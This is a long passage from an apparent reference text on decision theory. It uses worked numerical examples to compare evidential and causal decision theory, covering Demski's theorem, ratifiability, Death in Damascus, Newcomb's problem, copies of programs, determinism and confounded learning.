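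The definition also helps show where the two theories disagree. Skyrms points out that EDT's value for an act equals CDT's value for it after the agent has learned that it will do it: V(A) = U(A | A). *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, by Fusco, describes a similar collapse in the version of CDT that uses conditionals. EDT thus compares U(A | A) with U(B | B), which use different beliefs about the hidden facts. The test for whether A is ratifiable evaluates both acts using the beliefs the agent would have after learning that it will do A. In Demski's theorem, the known strategy d fixes the beliefs, so they are the same for every act.

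Some problems have no ratifiable act until the agent can randomise. In Death in Damascus, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. He may stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. If he decides on either city, he has reason to think that Death will be there and that he should choose the other. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, sets the utility of dying at −100 and of surviving at 0. Tossing a fair coin gives the man an expected utility of −50 wherever Death goes. If he stays with probability 0.6, Death will look for him in Damascus and his expected utility falls to −60. The even mixture is ratifiable, and game theory recommends it too.

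Allowing mixtures can also prevent the ratifiability requirement from leading to a bad choice. Harper discusses a game by Skyrms in which a predictor hides money under three shells and the player keeps what is under one of them. If the predictor expects the player to choose the first shell, it puts 10 cents there and nothing elsewhere. If it expects the second, it puts $10 under the second and $100 under the third; if it expects the third, it puts $20 under the third and $200 under the second. The only ratifiable pure act is choosing the first shell. But choosing the second with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and its expected payoff is about $73 if the predictor's forecasts follow the same proportions.

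This is possible because Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixed strategy the man chooses, but not how his chance device will turn out, whether the device is outside him or in his own head. This is the assumption that Demski named implementability three decades later, applied to Death.

Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that allowing mixtures always produces a ratifiable option if two conditions hold. Randomising must not itself make the agent worse off, and it must carry no evidence of its own, so that the agent's beliefs given a mixture are the corresponding average of its beliefs given the pure acts. In his counterexample, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it does not expect the agent to choose, but uses the red box if it expects the agent to randomise. An agent who settles on red would rather have blue, and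 one who settles on blue or on a mixture would rather have red, so no option is ratifiable.

Demski's theorem has the same gap. Suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever the agent's probability of choosing red is at most one half, and in the blue box otherwise. All four premises can hold, but no strategy is consistent, so the theorem is only trivially true because both theories accept nothing. Demski acknowledged that he had not proved that a consistent strategy always exists, and he thinks Taylor's existence proof fills the gap. Harper regards problems without a ratifiable option as "genuinely pathological" and does not mind if CDT gives no advice about them. Halpern is less comfortable with this, because randomising takes mental effort, and even a small penalty for that effort can leave an agent with no ratifiable option.

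### Can deliberation do the work of the premises?

Jeffrey thought that the beliefs an agent holds at the end of deliberation would screen off its act from the hidden facts. If that were always true, deliberation alone would make the two theories agree. Skyrms proved that it is not always true, using an example in which a "nice demon" has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and rewards the agent if the prediction is right. The reward is 1 unit if the demon correctly predicted the first act and 2 units if it correctly predicted the second. The agent is certain that the demon's prediction is right.

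As long as the agent might still do either act, EDT values the first at 1 and the second at 2. Suppose deliberation nevertheless ends with the first act. The agent is now sure that the demon predicted it, so CDT values the first act at 1 and the second at 0. CDT therefore favours the first act, while EDT favours the second until the last moment. The agent cannot coherently give up its certainty about the demon during deliberation, because someone could then sell it a set of bets on which it was bound to lose. Skyrms concludes that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation can make the theories agree from every starting point.

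Skyrms's example does not contradict Demski's theorem, because the demon tracks the act itself. If the demon could see only the agent's strategy, and the strategy gave each act at least a 1% chance, it would sometimes be wrong. The example therefore shows that the agreement comes largely from implementability and exploration, with little contribution from thinking hard.

Huttegger tries to get further by modelling deliberation, starting from James Joyce's requirement that a fully rational decision should use all available information, including what the agent learns from its own leanings. As the agent in his model deliberates, an act becomes more probable when its expected utility is higher. Separately, the probabilities of the hidden state given each act move toward each other until the act is no longer evidence about that state. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that completes this process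 takes both boxes. Huttegger does not claim that the process always finishes. It can stop early if, for instance, the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

Khan applies the model to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and f the probability that Death is in Aleppo if it flees. Under EDT, staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so the acts are equally good when s + f = 0.9. If s and f approach each other at the same speed, their sum never changes. An agent that starts with a sum above 0.9 ends up certain to stay, and one that starts below 0.9 ends up certain to flee. Joyce's version of CDT instead recommends fleeing with a probability slightly under one half. The evidential agent reaches that mixture only if its beliefs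 change along a very specific path. In Newcomb's problem, which act is better depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their sum. Once that difference reaches zero, two-boxing is better whatever path the agent's beliefs took.

Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the theories. That seems right for Huttegger's model, but the result does not transfer directly to Demski's theorem. In Huttegger's model, an agent that starts with s = 0.01 and f = 0.99 ends up certain that it will stay, while believing that Death, a reliable predictor, is equally likely to be in either city. An agent that met Demski's premises could not believe both things, because knowing its own strategy would give it strong evidence about where Death will be. For the theories to agree on the mixture, the act must stop being evidence about Death's location while the strategy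 remains evidence about it.

### Choosing without a randomiser

Few people or programs act by first choosing a set of probabilities and then randomising, and Demski admits that relying on a randomiser would take an extreme degree of trust. He therefore offers a version without one, in which D is the agent's forecast of its own act. A follows from D with certainty, because the agent does whatever has the highest expected utility given that forecast.

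Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors with Bob, and each is fairly good at predicting the other. If Alice expects to play rock, she worries that Bob has foreseen it and will play paper, so scissors looks better. But if she expects to play scissors, she worries that Bob will play rock, so paper looks better. She keeps changing her mind like this until she has to move. Her incentives push her away from certainty about what she will play, and she ends up with something like a mixed strategy although she never tosses a coin. Harper had similarly described the man in Damascus as turning himself into a chance device by reasoning himself into indifference.

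Demski requires Alice's forecast to be nearly accurate but not perfect, since with perfect self-knowledge she might never stop. As the permitted error shrinks, her forecast screens off her act from hidden factors, provided that the relation between the forecast and its causes is continuous. Without continuity, this can fail. Suppose an agent smokes if its forecast of smoking is above 0.5 and abstains if it is below, and the lesion raises the forecast from 0.4999 to 0.5001. Even if the agent knows its forecast to three decimal places, its act still reveals whether it has the lesion. Continuity rules this out because it requires agents with almost the same forecast to have almost the same probability of the lesion.

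Dropping the randomiser therefore does not remove the worry about interference. One has to assume that no hidden factor decides the choice when the options are close, instead of assuming that nothing tampers with the draw. In games like rock-paper-scissors, deliberation itself makes the options close. The version without a randomiser also needs a way to evaluate acts that the agent is sure it won't do, which Demski leaves open.

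### Choosing an act or choosing a mixture

The agent in the theorem ends up with a mixed strategy, but it calculates expected utilities only for acts. If it compared the strategies themselves, the conflict would return, because D can have hidden causes of its own. In the earlier population, people with the lesion settle on smoking with probability 0.9 and the others on 0.1. Under EDT, the strategy of smoking with probability 0.9 is worth 9 − 1,000 = −991, because it is a sure sign of the lesion, and the other strategy is worth 1. Under CDT, they are worth 9 − 500 = −491 and 1 − 500 = −499. EDT favours the low rate of smoking by 992 and CDT favours the high rate by 8, even though implementability holds perfectly.

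Demski replies that an agent that already knows its strategy cannot make the comparison, because every other strategy has probability zero and the agent cannot condition on having chosen one. He adds that his own reasoning here is too quick. The reply does look weak given Taylor's limits. If a limit lets an agent condition on an act with probability zero, it should also let the agent condition on a strategy with probability zero, and EDT and CDT would then rank the strategies differently. The theorem therefore depends on the agent evaluating its acts while treating its strategy as something it discovers about itself.

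### Do the premises bring in causal reasoning?

EDT appeals to many of its supporters because it needs no notion of causation. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel distinguishes conservative revisions of EDT from the radical view that only a causal theory can handle every case. The conservative revisions are supposed to reach the causal answer while keeping EDT's evidential spirit. Implementability is a statement about parents and arrows, so a critic may suspect that Demski's argument has slipped causal reasoning into EDT.

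The suspicion seems only half right. An EDT agent in the theorem uses only probabilities, not the causal arrows. These probabilities make its act independent of the lesion given its strategy, and someone who had never heard of causation could believe that. But the theorem does not explain why the agent should believe it, and the natural reason, that nothing interferes with the device, is a causal one. Demski answers that an agent that learned its causal graph through its own experiments would end up with a graph in which implementability holds, though he does not consider this answer very strong.

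Vassend argues the point further with an example that involves neither predictors nor lesions. A system works when two switches, U and X, are in the same position. U is up half the time, and X usually matches it. Someone who can't see U can force X up, force X down, or leave the system alone. Leaving it alone is best, because forcing X either way lowers the chance that the system works.

The two reasons, as they stand, are inconsistent under EDT. If the person's beliefs form a single probability distribution, the overall chance that the system works is an average of the chances given each of the three acts, weighted by how likely each act is. If the person might do any of the three, one of these chances cannot equal the average while the others are below it. Holding confounders fixed does not remove the inconsistency, because there are none. The two reasons are consistent under CDT, because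 CDT compares the undisturbed system with the same system after an intervention.

Suppose, with invented figures, that X matches U 95% of the time and the person meddles on 1% of occasions. The system works with probability 0.95 if left alone and 0.5 if the person forces X, so it works with probability 0.9455 overall. Under EDT, leaving it alone "raises" the probability from 0.9455 to 0.95, but only because the overall figure includes the occasions when the person meddles. EDT still ranks leaving it alone first. If the graph includes the person's act, as compatibility requires, CDT gives the three acts the same values as EDT does, and Demski's theorem still holds.

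Vassend anticipates this reply. He argues that to fill in the probabilities for the larger graph, the person first has to think about how the system behaves when nobody touches it, and then about what each intervention would change. This takes two distributions, and the difference between them is causal. He adds that if EDT's probabilities may come from any source, EDT can be made to give the same answer as CDT to every problem, and the dispute between the theories becomes empty. A supporter of EDT can answer that the person might have watched the system under all three treatments and recorded how often it worked. Those records would give the right conditional probabilities without any causal theory, as long as nothing that affected the system also influenced the person's choice of treatment.

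## What if something can foresee or copy the random choice?

An agent can know its own strategy exactly and still learn something from its act about things the act does not cause. This happens if a predictor can foresee the outcome of the agent's random draw, or if a distant copy of the agent makes the same draw. In both cases implementability fails.

### A predictor that foresees the draw

Gibbard and Harper (1978) introduced Death in Damascus to decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. Their Death makes his prediction weeks ahead and writes it in an appointment book. Harper later assumed that Death could predict the man's mixed strategy but not the outcome of his random draw. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, let Death foresee the outcome as well, at least if the man tosses a "mental coin". In their version, survival is worth $1,000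 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Suppose the man is 90% sure that he will stay. He is then 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so under CDT staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. That makes him more inclined to flee, which in turn makes Aleppo look more dangerous. On James Joyce's account of deliberation, he keeps adjusting until neither act looks better. If p is his probability of staying, and so also of Death being in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing 1,000p − 1. These are equal at p = 0.5005, where each act is worth $499.50. Tossing a coin with that bias looks as good to him as anything else, and he thinks his chance of surviving is about one half.

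In fact he always dies, because whenever the coin sends him to Aleppo, Death is in Aleppo too. CDT weights the outcomes of each act by the overall probability that Death is in each city, as if Death's location had no connection with the coin. After every toss, the man can truthfully say that he would have lived if he had gone to the other city. If he follows CDT, he would also overpay for a ticket that pays out if he survives. *Death in Damascus*, a page on LessWrong, bases a betting argument on this. Under EDT, staying is worth nothing and fleeing costs $1, so he should stay. CDT and EDT disagree even if the man knows his strategy, gives both acts some probability, and has an accurate causal graph. The only condition that fails is implementability, because whatever Death uses to foresee the coin is a second parent of the act.

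Now suppose Death knows the man's probabilities but has to draw from them independently. If the man stays with probability 0.5005, Death goes to Damascus with probability 0.5005. Each act is then worth $499.50 under EDT as well as CDT, and the man actually survives about half the time. Both still visit each city as often as before, but they no longer always end up in the same one.

Partial foresight gives results in between. Suppose Death foresees the draw on a share f of occasions and draws independently on the rest. CDT still recommends staying with probability 0.5005, because the overall chance of finding Death in each city hasn't changed. Under EDT, a man who knows that he stays with probability p values staying at 1,000(1 − f)(1 − p) and fleeing at 1,000(1 − f)p − 1. These are equal when

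p = 1/2 + 1 / (2,000(1 − f))

If Death foresees 90% of draws, EDT recommends staying with probability 0.505, and at 99% it recommends 0.55. At 99.9% and above, it recommends staying with certainty. EDT's mixture is therefore close to CDT's until Death's foresight is almost perfect, but the theories value the mixture differently even at lower accuracies. At 90%, the man survives only about one time in twenty, while CDT still values each act at $499.50.

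Levinstein and Soares let Death foresee the mental coin because otherwise he could not be the nearly perfect predictor the story requires. Nozick protected the predictor in Newcomb's problem differently, by having it leave the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Without such a rule, an agent could take only the opaque box with probability 0.51 and both boxes otherwise. A predictor that went by the more likely act would put in the million, and the agent would collect the extra $1,000 49% of the time. It would get $1,000,490 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for always taking one box.

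Nozick's rule does not violate implementability, because the predictor responds to the agent's strategy, not to the draw. But an agent that explores, giving each act a probability of at least 1%, counts as a randomiser, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent can infer this, so EDT and CDT both recommend that it take the $1,000 in the other box. Their agreement covers only agents that have already lost the million by meeting the exploration premise.

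### Paying for a better coin

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin that even Death cannot foresee. Death can still predict whether the man will buy the toss and, if not, where he will go. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) sets out Ahmed's calculation. Survival is worth 10 units, the journey is free, and the fee is Δ. If x is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, then under CDT staying is worth 10x, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x), and the coin is worth 5 − Δ. The first two values always average 5, so at least one is worth more than the coin, and CDT never recommends buying it. Under EDT, going to either city without the coin is worth about 0, so the man should pay any fee up to about 5 units.

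When the man chooses for himself, something that Death can read influences his act. The merchant's coin removes that influence, so in effect it lets the man implement the intervention do(a), which cuts every arrow into the act. An agent that follows CDT places no value on the coin because it already evaluates its acts using do(a), as if it had the coin.

Schwarz defends CDT in *Dicing with death*, a blog post that borrows Ahmed's title. A man who follows CDT cannot settle on either city. If he ends up undecided, something other than deliberation has to break the tie, and to him this tie-break looks like a chance device. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz works out the average payoffs for all four combinations:

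| What Death can foresee | Man who follows CDT | Man who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does worse only in Ahmed's own case. Even there, Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends staying undecided, since indecision is unstable, as is every choice. An undecided man can be sure that he will die, so buying the coin or going straight to either city looks better to him. But if he becomes sure that he will buy the coin, he has no more reason to expect Death in one city than in the other. Going straight to Aleppo then seems to offer the same chance of survival without the fee.

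To make buying the coin seem less obviously right, Schwarz supposes that the man must give up both his arms to get it. If he were sure he would buy it, he could apparently keep his arms and walk to Aleppo with an even chance of survival. But if he reasons this way and does walk to Aleppo, Death will have predicted that he would, so he has an even chance only if he actually buys the coin. Schwarz concedes that buying is the best of the unstable options.

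Lu objects that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can foresee every unaided choice but not a coin toss, and argues that buying loses its appeal once we have one. Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that accounting for risk aversion defeats one alleged counterexample to CDT and may weaken some others. But one of Ahmed's examples shows that risk aversion can't be the whole answer, and Solomon considers it an open problem how defenders of CDT should respond to purely unstable decisions.

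### Two copies of one program

Predictors like Death are imaginary, but exact copies are easy to make if the agent is a computer program. Jessica Taylor's objection to implementability was about such copies. If two copies of a deterministic program are far apart but have the same information, they will do the same thing, even if neither can work out in advance what that is. Randomising may not change this, because programs often get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a rule that computes a patternless-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. If both copies use the same seed, their draws will be the same.

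Suppose the copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each copy knows it has settled on cooperating with probability q. Under CDT, the other copy cooperates with probability q whatever this one does, so cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 3q. Under EDT, a copy that cooperates can be sure the other has cooperated too, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

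If the copies have different, unrelated seeds, then under EDT too, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 3q. Each copy knows the strategy they share, so its own draw gives no further information about the other's. Demski accepts this consequence of his argument. If a copy gives probability m to the seeds being the same, cooperating is worth 3m − 1 more than defecting under EDT, so the copy cooperates if m is above one third. Its choice then depends on a detail of its random number generator that most descriptions of the problem leave out.

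Programs can also be partly predictable to each other without being copies. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a post about idealised programs that learn to assign probabilities to facts, including each other's outputs, describes a game of matching pennies between an agent and a much more powerful opponent. The opponent can compute which move the agent rates highest but cannot foresee its exploratory moves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent gets 1 if the pennies differ, 0.1 if both show heads, and 0 if both show tails. The agent can fool the opponent only by exploring, so it does best to play heads nearly always and collect 0.1.

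If the agent only ever played tails as an experiment, tails would earn 1 every time and look like the better move. The agent would then choose tails deliberately, and the opponent would foresee it and play tails too. Play stabilises when one in ten of the agent's tails is exploratory, because tails then earns 0.1 on average, the same as heads. The opponent then plays tails 90% of the time when the agent plays tails, and never when the agent plays heads. Although the agent's exploration is completely private, its act is still strong evidence of the opponent's move, because most of its tails are deliberate and so foreseen.

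The post's convergence theorem excludes this situation by assuming that, in the long run, a player's move does not change the probabilities the player assigns to the other players' moves. A reader asked whether this assumption ever holds for perfectly symmetric players. It fails if the players share a random seed and know that they do.

### Counting the predictor as an effect

Demski argues that the causal graph in such cases is wrong. Under his law of logical causality, an agent must treat something as an effect of its act if learning about that thing would change the agent's probability for the act, even though the agent knows its decision. In the hard version of Death in Damascus, Death's location becomes an effect of where the man goes. In the prisoner's dilemma with a shared seed, the other copy's act becomes an effect of this one's. D is then the only parent of A, and CDT gives the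 same values as EDT: 0 for staying and −1 for fleeing in the first case, and 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting in the second. The rule doesn't change the graph for the original smoking lesion if the lesion affects the act only through the choice of strategy, because an agent that knows its strategy learns nothing about its act from the lesion.

Demski has in mind a version of CDT in which an agent controls everything that depends on the result of its reasoning, including the behaviour of other systems that carry out the same reasoning. This control is not physical causation. Levinstein and Soares develop a similar idea into functional decision theory. An agent that follows it asks what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output, and treats anything based on an accurate prediction of that output as dependent on it. Death's book lists Damascus because the man's procedure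 outputs "stay", so he should stay, and he should buy the merchant's coin if he can. An agent that follows the theory also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, unless the prediction has nothing to do with its reasoning. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed agent should take both.

Taylor objected that if each copy controls the other, the graph contains a loop, which a causal graph can't have. She largely accepted a reply that works for exact copies. The program's output is a single logical fact, so the graph needs only one node for it, with an arrow to each copy's act. Neither act causes the other, and an agent that decides the program's output decides both acts at once.

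The answer does not extend easily to programs that are alike but not identical. Suppose two different programs make the same choice in 90% of problems of a certain kind. If both follow Demski's rule, each must treat the other's act as an effect of its own, so no single graph without loops can satisfy both. A common cause, such as a method that both programs use, would avoid the loop. But it would influence each act other than through the agent's known strategy, so implementability would fail again.

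Taylor pointed out that some correlations are harmless. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal telling it which move to make, and no player gains by disobeying. The signals may be correlated, but a player that knows its own signal learns nothing more about the others from its act. The agents in Taylor's own construction, COEDT, know the probabilities of the oracle's random answers but not the answers themselves, so each agent still learns something from its act about what the others do. Levinstein and Soares want an agent to count an imperfect model of itself as partly dependent on its output, but they admit that nobody has a full theory of how similar two procedures must be for this, or of what would be true if a calculation had a result that it doesn't have.

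Demski's rule can also reverse causal arrows that are clearly correct. Suppose the lesion sometimes makes people smoke after their device has told them to abstain. The lesion is then evidence about the act even for an agent that knows its strategy, so the rule requires the agent to treat the lesion as an effect of smoking. Demski suggests this for a version in which the lesion acts like a trembling hand once the decision is made. With a 1% leak and a 1% exploration rate, CDT would then favour abstaining by about 160, as EDT does, even if a scan had shown the lesion years before. CDT would lose the distinction that made it recommend smoking.

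Levinstein and Soares describe another case that is a problem for the rule. A house may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether it does, and sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. If the letter arrives and she pays, there are no termites, and if she refuses, there are. EDT recommends paying, although paying does not affect whether the house has termites. If the predictor can foresee her random draw, the termites remain evidence about her act even when she knows her strategy, so Demski's rule treats them as an effect of whether she pays.

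The letter links the termites to the act because it depends on both the termites and the prediction. Stern's oracle created the same kind of link between smoking and the baby's genetic condition. The rule might avoid this result if it applied only to the beliefs the owner had before the letter came. Demski called the rule rough, and he agreed with a commenter that in one puzzle it would make the consistency of arithmetic an effect of the agent's act, which seems to cause problems for the agent.

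### Acts that the past and the laws determine

If determinism is true, the state of the universe yesterday and the laws of nature settle every act and the result of every coin toss. This usually doesn't matter to a randomising agent, which can ignore the causes of its draw if they have no other connection with anything it cares about, as with the last digit of a stopwatch. But Ahmed devised bets that make the agent care about exactly those causes.

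Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses one of them. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe yesterday at noon, combined with the actual laws, guarantees that the agent will not raise its arm. The agent is certain of determinism, and raising or not raising the arm counts as a bet on P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
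| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot influence yesterday or the laws, and raising its arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends raising it. But P is true exactly when the agent doesn't raise its arm, so the $10 prize and the $10 loss are impossible. An agent that raises its arm always loses $1, and an agent that keeps it down always wins $1. EDT recommends keeping it down, and Ahmed and Kment agree. Tossing a coin would not remove the conflict, because yesterday's state would determine the toss as well.

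In Ahmed's second case, an agent is confident that a deterministic law L is true and must either affirm or deny it. The agent wants only to say something true, so affirming L seems clearly right. But on a standard account of conditionals, if the agent had acted otherwise, the past would have been the same and the laws would have been slightly different. Suppose the past and L together dictate that the agent affirms L. If it had denied L, L would have been false and the denial true. Now suppose they dictate that the agent denies L. If it had affirmed L, L would have been false, and so would the affirmation. Denying is at least as good in both cases, so CDT permits or even requires the agent to deny something it firmly believes.

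Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep CDT but tell the agent to ignore outcomes it knows would break the laws. For each act, the agent sets aside the hypotheses on which the act would be unlawful, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and calculates expected utility as usual. In the bet on P, the only lawful result of raising the arm is losing $1, and that of not raising it is winning $1. An ordinary Newcomb problem contains no outcome that the agent knows to be unlawful, so the agent still takes both boxes.

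Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce, reply that an agent whose options are tied to deterministic hypotheses in this way has no real decision to make. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which each hypothesis rules out only one of three acts. The first act would pay 100 if hypothesis 1 were true, but hypothesis 1 determines that the agent won't do it. On the other hypotheses it pays nothing. The second and third acts each pay 10 on every hypothesis that allows them. Whichever hypothesis is true, the agent can still do either of two acts, so it does seem to have a decision to make. CDT can recommend the first act if the agent is confident enough of hypothesis 1, even though the agent can't get the 100. Under Sandgren and Williamson's rule, that act is worth 0 and the other two are worth 10 each. They leave open what an agent should do if it is 99% sure, but not certain, that an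 outcome would break the laws of nature.

Kment thinks that the important thing is to hold fixed every fact that the decision doesn't affect, and to assess each act on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. He shows that this amounts to a mixture of EDT and CDT. Suppose w is the agent's probability that facts outside its influence settle whether it does act a, given that they leave a possible. Then Kment's value for the act is

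K(a) = w · V(a) + (1 − w) · U(a)

where the agent calculates EDT's value V(a) on the assumption that those facts do settle the matter, and CDT's value U(a) on the assumption that they don't.

In one of Kment's examples, this rule and Sandgren and Williamson's recommend different acts. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and the agent did not see the result. Raising the arm is now a bet that either P is true or the coin landed heads, and not raising it is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. A winning bet pays $1. Each act could lawfully win or lose, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule sets nothing aside and recommends raising the arm, as CDT does. But P is false whenever the agent raises its arm, so raising it wins only if the coin landed heads, which has probability 0.4. Not raising it wins if the coin landed tails, which has probability 0.6. Kment's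 rule gives these probabilities and so recommends not raising it.

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz does not accept Ahmed's verdict about the past. He compares P to a prediction in Newcomb's problem. It would be good news if P were true, but the agent can't control that. It can control whether it gets the extra $9. Schwarz also suspects that some of the example's appeal comes from how people imagine the bet being settled. If a bookmaker pays out after watching the agent's arm, the money depends on the act and not on the remote past, and CDT then also recommends leaving the arm down. He finds the case about the laws more worrying, because there he shares Ahmed's view that the agent should affirm L.

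The philosopher Cian Dorr holds that, if determinism is true, the past would have been slightly different had the agent acted differently. If CDT uses this account of conditionals, it gives Ahmed's answers in both cases. Dorr's account resembles Demski's rule because both make an earlier event depend on what the agent does now. Schwarz objects that not raising the arm would then accompany a favourable past without bringing it about, and he sees no reason to credit the act for that past. This objection also applies to Demski's rule when the earlier event is a lesion or a letter, but it has less force for an exact copy, because the agent's act and the copy's come from the same calculation.

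Suppose an agent applies Kment's rule to Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 under EDT, while under CDT they are worth $500,000 and $501,000. If w is the same for both acts, the rule favours one-boxing once w is above about 0.1%, so an agent that gave even a small probability to determinism would take one box.

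But if the agent is certain that earlier facts give its act a chance of 0.9999 without settling it, w is zero and the agent should take both boxes. If it then becomes certain that those facts do settle the act, it switches from preferring two boxes by $1,000 to preferring one box by $979,000. Kment replies that this jump is reasonable, because what the agent should believe on the assumption that an act is possible also changes abruptly. If each act has even a tiny chance, both are possible, and the agent learns nothing about the box by assuming that one of them is. If earlier facts settle the act, one-boxing is possible only for an agent that will one-box, and that agent probably has a million in the box.

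By this standard, even a very strong hidden influence would not justify departing from CDT if the agent was certain that it never completely determined the act. If a lesion gave its carriers a 0.9999 chance of smoking but never settled whether they smoked, Kment's rule would treat it like a lesion with no influence. Under EDT, by contrast, a 1% leak was enough to cancel the advantage of smoking at an even mixture. Kment's rule depends on whether anything outside the agent's influence completely determines the act, whereas the agreement between EDT and CDT depends on how much the act reveals about the things the agent cares about. An act can reveal a good deal about them if it comes from a chancy device with a small leak, and nothing important even if a pseudorandom generator completely determines it.

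## Can an agent learn what causes what if its own experiments are confounded?

Until now the agent has known its causal graph from the start. A real agent has to learn the graph, partly by trying acts and watching what follows. Demski thinks this lends implementability some support. An agent that learns by experiment treats its own acts as random trials. If some factor is present more often when the agent acts than when it doesn't, the agent concludes that the act causes the factor. But a factor that influenced the act would show the same correlation, so the agent will mistake a hidden cause of its act for an effect. If this happens with every hidden parent of A, then D is the only parent of A in every graph the agent can learn. Thought experiments in which implementability fails would then describe situations that no such agent could recognise.

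### A cause that looks like an effect

The following example is this reference's own. To let a single agent collect data, suppose the lesion is present in half of all rounds and absent in the rest. The agent loses 1,000 units in each round with the lesion. It learns whether the lesion was present only after acting. Smoking still adds 10 units. The agent uses a 50:50 mixture with a leak rate of 20%, so in one round in five it smokes if the lesion is present and abstains if it is absent, whatever its device selects.

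In 1,000 rounds, the lesion is present in 500. The leak makes the agent smoke in 100 of those rounds, and the device makes it smoke in half of the other 400, for a total of 300. In the 500 rounds without the lesion, only the device can make the agent smoke, and it does so in 200. The lesion is therefore present in 300 of the 500 rounds in which the agent smokes and in 200 of the 500 in which it abstains.

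Suppose instead that the device works perfectly and that smoking causes the lesion, raising its chance from 40% to 60%. The agent again smokes about 500 times and finds the lesion in about 300 of those rounds and 200 of the others. More rounds at the same mixture would not help the agent tell the two situations apart, because each combination of act and lesion has the same probability in both.

In fact, the agent can always find a graph that fits its records and has no arrow into A except the one from D. For any strategy d, act a and other facts x, the rules of probability give

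P(d, a, x) = P(d) P(a | d) P(x | a, d)

In the graph for this product, D influences A, and both of them influence everything else. But the same rules also give

P(d, a, x) = P(x) P(d | x) P(a | d, x)

and in the graph for this product, everything else influences the strategy and the act. The records fit both graphs equally well. They allow the agent to believe in implementability, but they are not evidence for it.

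An agent that concludes from its confounded experiments that smoking causes the lesion will choose badly. It calculates from its records that smoking gains 10 units but loses 200 through the lesion, so abstaining comes out 190 units better under both CDT and EDT. Learning by experiment has made the two theories give the same answer, but they are using a false causal graph. The lesion is present in half of all rounds whatever the agent does, so abstaining only loses the 10 units. Anyone who set the agent's act with a separate, working coin would soon discover this.

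This problem also arises in machine learning when a program learns from records of someone else's acts. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) discusses the case where the records leave out a confounder. According to *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018), researchers usually can't estimate the effect of an intervention from such data without further assumptions, and they often can't check whether their data meet those assumptions. One remedy is to let the program run its own experiments, but a leak would confound those too.

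### Changing the mixture

The agent can also vary its chance of smoking between experiments. Suppose it runs 1,000 rounds with a 10% chance of smoking and another 1,000 with a 90% chance. The lesion should be more common in the second set if smoking causes it, but equally common in both if the lesion causes some of the smoking.

| Chance of smoking in the mixture | Rounds with the lesion, if smoking causes it | Rounds with the lesion, under the leak | Smoking rounds with the lesion, under the leak |
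|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 50% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 58% | 50% | 56% |

If smoking causes the lesion, the lesion should appear in 160 more rounds at the 90% mixture than at the 10% mixture, and luck would rarely produce a difference of more than about 45. The lesion should be present in 60% of smoking rounds at every mixture, whereas under the leak this share falls from 78% at the 10% mixture to 56% at the 90% mixture. The leak also makes the agent smoke in 18% of rounds when it meant to smoke in 10%.

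An agent that acts on the false graph runs this test unintentionally. If it decides that smoking is dangerous, it might cut its chance of smoking to 1% and expect the lesion in about 40% of rounds, but the lesion will still appear in 50%. A simple learner that keeps only an average result for each act may never notice this mismatch. At the new mixture, the lesion is present in 96% of the rounds in which the agent smokes and in 44% of the others, so smoking looks even more dangerous than before.

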